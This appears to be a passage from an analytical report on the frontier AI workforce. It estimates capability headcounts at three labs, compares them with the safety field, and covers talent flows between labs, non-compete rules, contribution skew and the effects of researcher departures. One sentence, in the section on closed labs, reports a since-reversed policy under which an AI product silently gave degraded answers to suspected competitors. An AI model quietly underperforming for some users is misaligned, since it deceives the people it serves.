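The table applies it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. The shares are averages across the three labs because there is too little evidence to choose separate shares for each lab.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
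|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI headcount | 4,500 | 6,500 | 8,000 |
| Anthropic headcount | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Google DeepMind headcount | 6,000 | 6,700 | 9,400 |
| Total headcount | 15,800 | 18,500 | 22,700 |
| Technical share | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of technical staff on capability work | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| **Capability staff** | **about 2,000** | **about 4,400** | **about 9,500** |

For OpenAI, the low case assumes no net hiring since March, and the high case assumes it reached its year-end target early. The middle case is a little over halfway between the two. Anthropic's number is the same in all three cases because it comes from the company's filing. For Google DeepMind, the high case adds a year of growth at the earlier rate to the autumn 2025 estimate of 6,700. The middle case assumes that estimate was too high by about as much as the division has grown since. The low case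 is the 6,000 that the LessWrong writer used.

The technical share includes engineers placed with customers, whom the next factor removes. Sales, excluding roles that help customers adopt AI, made up 20% of Anthropic's openings in March and 11% of OpenAI's. The labs also employ lawyers, recruiters, accountants, policy staff and managers without technical duties. If sales makes up about 15% of staff and these other groups together make up another 15%, the technical share is about 70%. The middle and low cases assume more non-technical staff. Google DeepMind's technical share may be above average because other parts of Google sell its models.

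The last factor is the least certain. Research made up 12% of all openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If 60% of the openings were technical, research would account for 20% and 12% of technical openings, respectively. Adding some data and infrastructure engineers brings the low case to 25%. The middle case of 40% assumes that research is more common among existing technical staff than among the advertised technical jobs. The high case of 60% includes many borderline jobs, such as making models run faster for customers. The remaining 40% covers products, deployment, security, safety and projects such as robotics.

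In the middle case, 24% of all employees do capability work, with a range of 12.5% to 42% across cases. The middle estimate falls between the shares from the credits for GPT-5 (about 17%) and Gemini 1.5 (over 25%). This supports the estimate only weakly, because the credit lists have problems of their own.

If the same share of staff works on capabilities at all three labs, the middle case gives about 1,300 capability staff at Anthropic and about 1,600 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These numbers are much less reliable than the total. Google DeepMind's smaller sales force would raise its figure, while its work on robotics and other research that doesn't improve its main models would lower it.

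The high estimate is nearly five times the low one, and most of that gap comes from the share of technical staff on capability work. With the other inputs at their middle values, changing this share alone moves the result from about 2,800 to 6,700. Better headcounts would therefore help less than better data on this share. If each lab published how many people were working on its next model, and which jobs it had included, most of the uncertainty would disappear. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) offers a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which could show how the mix of hiring changes but not who already works there.

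The estimate leaves out the other labs. Adding the 1,103 names in the credits for Llama 3 and the three Chinese models gives totals of about 3,100, 5,500 and 10,600. These totals are crude, since the lists are old and omit xAI, Zhipu and any unnamed staff, but they suggest that the draft treaty's estimate of 5,000 technical staff at top companies is closer to the number doing capability work than to the number of all technical staff, which in the middle case is about 11,000 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alone.

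These headcounts don't show how many of these people are needed for progress. If Luan is right that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to train a frontier model, and all of them worked at these three labs, they would be about 3% of the capability staff in the middle case. The other 97% could still be needed to carry out the 150's decisions, or a lab could manage with far fewer of them.

### Compared with the safety field

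The usual point of comparison is the number of people who work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time workers did technical research and about 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical questions, for a total of 1,100. The count includes universities, charities and government bodies as well as companies. The figure for each organisation is what the post calls an intuitive guess, based on its team page, LinkedIn and its published work.

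The post's growth rates are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. At those rates, the field would have had about 1,400 people in autumn 2026. The middle estimate of 5,500 capability staff at all the labs considered here is about four times that number. The ratio is just over two to one in the low case and between seven and eight to one in the high case. About 730 of the 1,400 would be technical safety researchers, and the middle estimate of capability staff is between seven and eight times that number.

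The safety count may be too low. Readers of the post were surprised that it listed only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40. The author had tried to count teams that worked full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and agreed that many other employees might work on these some of the time. Another reader noticed that the new estimates for past years were higher than the old ones, and suggested that the current count might also need to rise by 50% to 100%.

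That second argument is weaker than it looks, because much of the upward revision for earlier years comes from a changed assumption, which is not evidence that the post missed people in 2025. The old version let organisations grow from one person. The new version assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded, so it assigns Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers from 2010. The same assumption makes growth look too slow. The post's estimates of 300 technical workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, which is still far below the growth in total staff at Anthropic or OpenAI. It is unclear how far it is below the growth in their capability staff, because so many of their new employees work in sales.

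The gap is wider inside the labs. The post lists a total of 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or about one for every 50 capability staff in the middle case. Doubling the safety figure to allow for an undercount would still leave about one for every 26. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) gives a more recent guess that is higher but vaguer, saying the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means about 300 people at the three labs, there would be one for every 15 capability staff.

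All these ratios depend on how we classify jobs that serve both safety and capability. Reclassifying a few hundred of these people would change the ratio inside the labs far more than it would change the estimate of capability staff.

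## How far the talent is concentrated, and how it moves between labs

Roughly 4,400 people do capability work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether they make up most of the field depends on who else is counted as part of it. Researchers at different labs may also live in the same few cities and countries, or have learned the work in the same earlier teams. If they trained together, a pledge could spread between labs through former colleagues.

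### The share held by three labs

A simple measure of concentration is the share of a group that its three largest members hold:

top-three share = capability staff at the three largest labs ÷ capability staff in the whole pool

The table starts from the middle estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and widens the pool one step at a time. The figures for Meta and the first three Chinese labs are the draft treaty's counts of the names credited on one model from each lab. The last three additions are guesses, included only to show how the share changes as the pool widens.

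| Added to the pool | People added | Total | Top-three share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 4,400 | 4,400 | 100% |
| Meta | 560 | 4,960 | 89% |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | 540 | 5,500 | 80% |
| xAI, ByteDance, Zhipu and other developers | 1,500 (guess) | 7,000 | 63% |
| New start-ups | 500 (guess) | 7,500 | 59% |
| Academics who develop training methods | 3,000 (guess) | 10,500 | 42% |

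The 80% in the third row would be 65% with the low estimate for the three leading labs and 90% with the high one. Replacing the 3,000 academics with the 70,000 or so people who attend top AI conferences would cut the final share to about 6%. The narrow pools cover people who do the work now, while the wide ones include people labs could hire to replace them.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a larger count by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical careers through public information. In August 2026 Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and customer-facing staff. If the three leading labs have 11,000 technical staff, the middle estimate, they would account for about half of that total. The true share is probably lower, because the 11,000 includes engineers who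 work with customers and Zeki may have missed people with little public record.

Counting models instead of people changes which labs lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. Anthropic released only seven. This measure favours labs that release many models over those that assign most of their staff to a few.

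### Countries and cities

Estimates of how AI talent is divided among countries usually rely on authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 59% of a sample of 675 authors worked at American institutions in 2019 and 11% at Chinese ones. In a second sample, from 2022, the American share was 42% and the Chinese share 28%. Many of these authors are academics, so the figures are better evidence of where labs can recruit than of who builds frontier models now.

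Few of the Chinese researchers already in America went home. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at one, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. But a single return can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

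The bigger change seems to be that fewer people come to America in the first place. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that more Chinese researchers are staying at home, although their data on this is limited.

A strong lab can recruit largely from people who never left their home country, as DeepSeek has done. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), published by the Hoover Institution, established affiliations for 271 of the 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. Of these 271, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty authors had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China.

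Thirty-one people worked on all seven DeepSeek papers. An earlier Hoover Institution study also found 31 people who worked on all of the first five. Unless a change of method altered the list, these are the same people, since anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five. DeepSeek would then have kept its most regular authors through two more models, the second released in April 2026. Some may have left since, and the most regular authors aren't necessarily the most important. Only ten of the 31 have purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience may be more common in this group than among the other authors. The credits for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 list only names, so they don't show whether Alibaba and Moonshot AI recruited in the same way.

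Over 65% of AI engineers in the United States live in or around San Francisco and New York, according to SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses career data. Many of these engineers build products on other companies' models, so the figure is only a rough guide to where frontier researchers live. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Google DeepMind's share of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki tracked fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, while Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most.

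### Labs founded by people from other labs

Professional lineage is harder to measure because most of the public evidence is about founders. The table covers eight labs whose founders made news.

| Lab | Founders | Previous employer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Group of former executives and staff | OpenAI |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | OpenAI |
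| Periodic Labs | William Fedus | OpenAI |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | Google DeepMind |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Google DeepMind |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google and Google DeepMind |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Meta |

People from OpenAI founded half of these labs, and people from OpenAI or Google founded all but one. The list doesn't show the true shares among all new labs, because reporters focus on founders who are already famous.

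Most of the staff at a new lab have not worked at the leading ones. FutureSearch, whose estimates are rough because they are machine-made, could confirm two senior people from leading labs at Safe Superintelligence, four or five at Ineffable Intelligence and five to nine at Thinking Machines Lab. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, but only a few can be identified as senior researchers from those labs. If these counts are roughly right, a few experienced people can be enough to start a lab, provided they can recruit and train others.

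Some founders keep ties to their old employer. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its cloud computing, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). Axios expects large companies to buy some start-ups that run short of resources, bringing former employees' ideas back in-house. Google had already done something similar with Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper. He left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving again for OpenAI.

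### The moves of 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025 Meta was staffing a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, refused to match the offers because he thought that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

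Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), a machine-generated list of moves reported in the press, lists twelve researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta that year. It cites Reuters for three of them, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, whom Meta hired together from OpenAI's Zurich office. It cites Bloomberg for Shengjia Zhao, who soon became chief scientist of Meta's new unit. Some people moved in the other direction, including Angela Fan, who left Meta for OpenAI in July.

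A year later the best-known departures were from Google DeepMind, which, according to Fortune (2026), used to brag that no one ever left. Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, announced that he was leaving. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, said that he was going to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on proteins and later on Gemini, followed him. Anthropic also hired Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who joined in May to build a pretraining team (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*).

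Zeki's data covers many people whose moves never made the news. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Google DeepMind probably gained more specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound than it lost. Nolan reports a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but Google DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. On these figures, for every 100 people who left, 19 of them specialists, it would have hired 200, 31 of them specialists.

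Lists of named moves miss most of this movement. Keenable's software produced several lists covering roughly the same 20 months. The shortest, in *The talent war runs one way* (2026), has 14 moves, and the longest, in *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026), has 68. The first describes a flow into OpenAI and Anthropic, while the second puts Meta at the centre, with 29 arrivals and 18 departures. The lists differ in which labs they include and how they remove duplicates, so they are more useful for finding the original press reports than for measuring flows.

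Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026) lists 51 moves, six of them from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. If even 200 researchers and engineers left Google DeepMind in a year, Zeki's figure of 25% going to Anthropic would mean 50 such moves in that year alone. The people missing from the list are probably less famous on average, but they may include some of the engineers a training run depends on most.

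### How many people stay

SignalFire calculated what share of new employees were still at each company after two years. The last column converts that share into a yearly loss, assuming people left at a constant rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

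These rates describe people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so they predate Meta's recruiting drive and the departures of 2026. They also cover all kinds of employees and rely on LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new. Even at the lowest yearly rate of loss, a lab would lose more than a tenth of a group of recruits in a year without any protest or rival's campaign.

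Zeki instead compares hires with exits. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios depend on how fast a lab grows as well as how well it retains staff. Suppose two labs with 100 researchers each lose ten in a year, and one hires 20 people while the other hires 220. Their ratios are 2 to 1 and 22 to 1, although both kept the same share of their staff. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew about 152% a year and Google DeepMind's 27%, so part of the gap between their ratios reflects Anthropic's faster hiring.

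Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noticed that Google DeepMind's ratio worsened as the lab tightened its rules on publishing research. The rules may have driven some people away, but the ratio alone can't separate their effect from that of the very high pay Meta was offering over the same period, or the shares OpenAI and Anthropic could offer ahead of a possible stock market listing.

### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

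A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. Some employers instead use garden leave, paying someone who has resigned but giving them no work until their notice ends. Google DeepMind was reportedly enforcing non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers while paying their normal salaries (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Jumper announced his move to Anthropic in June 2026 but will probably not start until 2027 because of such a restriction, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*.

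Whether a lab can enforce a non-compete clause depends largely on where the employee works. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all such clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually change labs at once. English courts enforce a clause if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. A researcher in London could challenge a twelve-month ban as too long, but would risk a lawsuit by ignoring it. Chinese law allows clauses of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, provided the employer pays compensation.

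Under these clauses, researchers who change employers temporarily stop doing frontier work. If 100 researchers a year left London for rival labs, six-month clauses would keep about 50 of them idle at any given time, and twelve-month clauses about 100. When a researcher in California switches labs, the field may lose only a few weeks of work. Departures from London could therefore slow frontier progress more than the same number from San Francisco, even if every researcher ended up at a competitor.

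### Does movement spread the know-how?

Much of what researchers bring to a new lab is tacit knowledge, which they learned by practice and haven't written down. Their moves between labs can therefore make the frontier less dependent on any one company without making it less dependent on a small group of people.

Suppose ten people know how to rescue a failing training run, and all of them work at one lab. If five join a rival, the rival can continue when the first lab gets into trouble. But removing the skill from both labs would still require all ten to leave. That number rises only when they teach others, for example to 20 if each trains one colleague.

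Some well-known researchers have changed labs more than once. According to the list of 51 moves, Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI in January 2026 and joined Google DeepMind in August. Luke Metz made the same first move and then went to Meta. Several labs could learn from each man, but the moves added nobody to the field.

The labs also hire many people from outside the small circle of frontier researchers, even if senior posts often go to people already in it. Swaps between labs can't explain how quickly the wider workforce has grown. The Pragmatic Engineer found that Anthropic and OpenAI both recruit most often from Google and then from Meta, and that their other main sources include Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks and Stripe, a payments company that doesn't train frontier models. Google DeepMind gets more staff by internal transfer than from any outside company.

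This reduces dependence on that circle only if the newcomers learn enough. People who have worked at several labs may be good teachers because they have seen more than one way of training a model. They could also help organise a pledge across companies, since they would know people at each one.

### The case against closed labs

Some researchers object to so much talent working in closed labs. On 30 June 2026 the Laude Institute, led by Andy Konwinski, held a meeting called Open Frontier in San Francisco. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports that the researchers, executives and academics there worried that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed labs.

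In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that when scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few companies, a few people decide which research is allowed. His example is an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He wants a shared research organisation with public and private funding, a lot of computing power and access to the best models. He admits that its budget could not match those of the largest labs.

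The main argument for keeping frontier work in a few labs is that wide access to powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Konwinski agrees that this is a danger but thinks that more outside researchers would find more mistakes, as happened in medicine and aviation. This argument is more convincing for testing finished models than for publishing training methods, because nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is published.

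Google DeepMind's responses have been about publishing and competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had imposed a six-month delay on some sensitive papers to keep rivals from benefiting. The lab replied that it remained committed to publishing and that its new policies would still let its teams contribute to the wider field. Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, said in June 2026 that talent was moving between all the leading labs and that Google won its fair share. That may be true, but it doesn't address Konwinski's objection to how much talent those labs hold between them. At least 60% of Google DeepMind's recent leavers went to three of its largest rivals.

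Universities still employ many researchers, though. Of the 87 whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still in America, 40 were professors and 41 worked for companies. The sample may overstate the universities' share, since it began with people who published at an academic conference. The shared organisation that Konwinski proposes could give such academics experience of large training runs. It would also give the labs more people to hire if their own researchers refused to work, which would weaken a pledge by the current staff.

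## How unequal contributions are, and what happens when key people leave

If a few researchers produce most of a lab's advances, the lab may not be able to make up for losing ten of them by hiring a hundred competent people. Outsiders can't measure how unequal contributions at a frontier lab are (the contribution skew), so estimates rely on data from academic science and open-source software, where anyone can count each person's output.

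### Evidence from science and software

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) calls the distribution of papers, funding and citations among scientists "extremely skewed". It cites research going back to 1926, when Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors who publish a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number. For every 100 people who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. Derek de Solla Price later proposed that half of all papers in a field are written by the square root of its number of authors, which would mean 100 people in a field of 10,000. Tests of Price's rule have usually found less concentration than it predicts. Even among the 112 star scientists studied in *Superstar Extinction*, the number of papers each had published ranged from 25 to 473.

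About two-thirds of the 133 open-source software projects that Avelino and colleagues examined depended on one or two developers. Programmers also work at very different speeds. In a 1968 experiment, the slowest of twelve experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. That ratio exaggerates the difference in skill, because it compares only the two extremes and the programmers didn't all use the same computer system or language.

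Counts of papers and code show whose name is on the work, but not how much the field would have lost without that person. In the life sciences, the head of a laboratory is by convention the last author on its papers, even when a junior colleague did the experiments. At an AI lab, whoever gets the most chips will probably have the most results. These counts also miss people who mainly advise their colleagues, as Jabrayilzade and colleagues pointed out for software. Contributions could therefore be more or less unequal than the counts suggest.

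### How many people produce half of the output

Coelho asked how many departures would halve the pace of progress. He then asked whether it was reasonable to assume about 10,000 researchers whose contributions follow an 80/20 Pareto distribution, with a fifth of them doing four-fifths of the work. He was most curious to hear from people who know the labs well how unequal research contributions are.

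In a Pareto distribution, the same inequality repeats within the top group. If the top fifth of 10,000 people do 80% of the work, then the top fifth of those 2,000 do 80% of that 80%. So 400 people do 64% of the work and, by the same step, 80 people do 51%. A formula gives the share for a top group of any size:

share of output from the top *p* = *p*^(1 − 1/α)

Here *p* is the top group's share of all researchers, and α (alpha) sets how unequal contributions are, with values closer to 1 meaning more inequality. The 80/20 pattern requires an α of about 1.16, which makes the exponent about 0.139. Under that pattern, the top 1% produce about 53% of all output, and the top 0.67% produce half. That is about 67 of Coelho's 10,000 researchers, or about 27 of 4,000, which is close to the middle estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

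With 10,000 researchers, each of the 67 would contribute, on average, about 150 times as much as each of the others. That falls within the range of 24 to 999 implied by the LessWrong writer's Fermi estimate, but neither number comes from data on AI labs. The result also changes quickly with the assumed inequality:

| Share of output from the top fifth | α | Share from the top 1% | People who produce half, out of 10,000 | People who produce half, out of 4,000 |
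|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (everyone equal) | none | 1% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1.76 | 14% | 2,000 | 800 |
| 60% | 1.46 | 23% | about 1,130 | about 450 |
| 70% | 1.28 | 36% | about 440 | about 175 |
| 80% | 1.16 | 53% | about 67 | about 27 |
| 85% | 1.11 | 63% | about 10 | about 4 |

Lowering the top fifth's share of the work from 80% to 70% makes the core more than six times as large. Yet few people could say from experience whether their workplace is closer to an 80/20 pattern or a 70/30 one, in which the top 30% do 70% of the work.

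The formula also treats researchers as a continuous distribution instead of separate people, which distorts the shares of the top few. It implies that the single best of 10,000 researchers produces 28% of all output. Suppose instead that contributions are almost inversely proportional to rank, so that the second-best person does about half as much as the best and the tenth-best about a ninth. The top fifth still do 80% of the work, but the number of people needed for half of it rises from 67 to about 135. With 4,000 researchers, it rises from 27 to about 60. Coelho's assumptions therefore support an estimate of roughly a hundred people, but not one as precise as 67.

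A more serious problem is that output falls by half only if nobody takes over any of the work of those who leave, and Coelho allows the labs to hire at once. Suppose that over the following year the successors do a quarter as much as the people they replace. Then losing the top 67 cuts output by 37.5%, and halving output takes about 540 departures. If the successors do half as much, losing the top 67 cuts output by a quarter, and output would halve only if all 10,000 left. The quality of the successors therefore matters at least as much as how unequal contributions are.

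The calculation also assumes that progress is proportional to total output. With diminishing returns to researchers, losing half the output would slow progress by less than half. But the loss could be greater than calculated if those who stay become less productive without their best colleagues. Studies have measured this effect among the colleagues of scientists who died or lost their posts.

### When scientists die or lose their posts

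Researchers often quit because a project is going badly, so a slowdown after they leave may have happened anyway. Sudden deaths are a better test of the effect of losing a researcher because they are unrelated to how the work was going.

Azoulay and colleagues identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, and followed their coauthors at medical schools, for a total of 5,267 pairs of scientist and coauthor. They measured output by papers published, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals. After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8% relative to that of similar researchers whose own eminent coauthor had not died, and it did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues found no effect when they assigned invented dates of death to the eminent scientists who had lived, so the method doesn't seem to produce such a fall by itself.

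The coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's lost the most, about 12%. Coauthors who had worked at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere, and coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency lost no more than coauthors of other stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that losing the star's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing the star's influence, though they say they couldn't rule out every kind of influence, such as favours from journal editors.

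The average star had 47 such coauthors. Losing 5% to 8% of each one's output adds up to the output of two to four average coauthors, on top of what the star would have produced alone. The loss took three or four years to become clear, so a one-year test like Coelho's would miss most of it. The delay was partly because colleagues could keep using the star's last ideas for a while.

Losing an ordinary collaborator also does damage. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined tax and patent records to study 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years later, their surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. Most of the decline came from inventions the two would have made together. Pairs seemed to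 have become more productive as they learned to work with each other, so an equally talented replacement would need time to reach the same level.

By contrast, Jaravel and colleagues found no harm to inventors at the same company who had never worked directly with the person who died. These inventors' patents even rose slightly, and the researchers suggest they may have gained promotions or resources.

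In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany to see how employers respond. The inventors' collaborators as a whole became moderately less productive, but those who worked for the same employer did not. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. The promotions came before any difference in productivity appeared, so they can't simply have been rewards for better work. Poege and colleagues think that an employer in a hurry to continue a project depends on the people who already know it, and gives them more resources or better conditions.

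This is probably the closest parallel to a lab losing one researcher. It is less reassuring about a walkout, because the people an employer would promote after one resignation might leave too.

Whole fields can recover as well. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the narrow research areas in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died. After the deaths, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these areas, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The others had written most of the papers to begin with, so total output rose by about 5%, though this figure is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

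The newcomers mostly came from other fields, relied less on the star's work and were especially likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had blocked them by controlling money or journals. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Something similar could happen inside an AI lab if a research chief's departure freed chips for ideas that the chief had rejected. Luan has warned that young researchers at large labs wait behind their seniors, which suggests that many people would be ready to use those chips.

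But a biologist with a new idea can apply for a grant, while a newcomer to frontier AI needs a large share of some company's chips. The 2019 study warns against applying its results to "big science", where expensive equipment can leave a field with only a handful of large teams, and frontier AI fits that description.

The best evidence on losing many people at once comes from Nazi Germany. The government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwanted scientists in 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the two losses. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), while losing 10% of its physical facilities reduced it by 0.05. Only the damage from losing scientists persisted, and it was much greater when the scientists were stars.

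This suggests that a mass departure can do more lasting harm than a series of single deaths. The comparison with AI is weak, because a university department of the 1930s needed far less equipment than a frontier lab, and dictatorship and war made it hard to recruit replacements. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so Germany lost more than science as a whole did. Similarly, when a lab's staff join a rival, the lab loses more than frontier AI research as a whole.

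### Departures from AI labs

There are too few frontier labs to repeat these studies on them. Their releases are also a slow and unreliable measure of a departure's effect, because a new model reflects decisions made many months earlier, and the lab has usually bought more chips and hired more people in the meantime. The best-known departures can still show whether a lab can stay competitive after losing important people.

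At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. At least six of the 31 people who wrote the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model, were among Anthropic's founders, including the paper's first author, Tom Brown. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 took almost three more years. The departures may have contributed to the longer wait, but the size of the new training run and OpenAI's months of testing before release could equally explain it. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, so even if OpenAI slowed down, the field had gained another lab.

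The paper that introduced Meta's first Llama model in February 2023 had 14 authors. Business Insider reported that only three of them still worked at Meta by May 2025. Two of the others, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-founded Mistral AI in 2023. That September, Mistral released a small model that, in the company's own tests, beat a version of Llama 2 nearly twice its size.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 a year later. Llama 3 was a strong model, although several of the original authors had already left. Llama 4 disappointed many users, and Meta began its expensive recruiting drive soon afterwards. The disappointment is hard to attribute to the departures, because hundreds of people had contributed to Llama 3, Llama 4 also used a new network design, and management decisions may have mattered too.

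OpenAI lost another group of senior people in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May, and John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of its work on reinforcement learning, went to Anthropic in August. In September Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. William Fedus and the researchers who went to Meta left in 2025.

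OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, less than two weeks before Murati's announcement. It announced a much stronger successor, o3, that December and released GPT-5 the following August. By July 2026 it had reached GPT-5.6. These releases don't clearly show that the departures halved OpenAI's speed, as the LessWrong writer thought plausible, but they don't rule it out. The people who left had helped develop some of these models, and OpenAI's headcount grew almost sixfold between late 2023 and March 2026, so it might have moved even faster without the departures.

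Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven other founders, and at least half of the twelve had left by February 2026. Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025. The company released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, and has continued to release new versions. During the same period it built one of the world's largest computing clusters and hired many more researchers, either of which could have hidden the effect of losing founders.

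Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021, returned in 2024 and later left again, which allows a rough comparison of Google with and without him. While he was away, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, got a poor reception. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) says that after his return he was widely credited with helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT.

But Google had merged its two main AI groups in 2023 and released Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 before he returned. The later improvement may be due as much to that merger, or to Google's chips, as to him. The deal that brought him back cost $2.7 billion, according to The Information, but that price doesn't measure his worth because it also covered Character.AI's technology and other members of his team.

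Shazeer was a vice president of engineering and a co-lead of Gemini when he announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). His absence could therefore affect how Google manages its research as well as which ideas it has. The models Google released in the first months after he left are a poor test of this, because the company would have planned much of the work on them while he was still there. Any benefit to OpenAI will also take time to appear, and could offset some or all of the loss to frontier AI progress.

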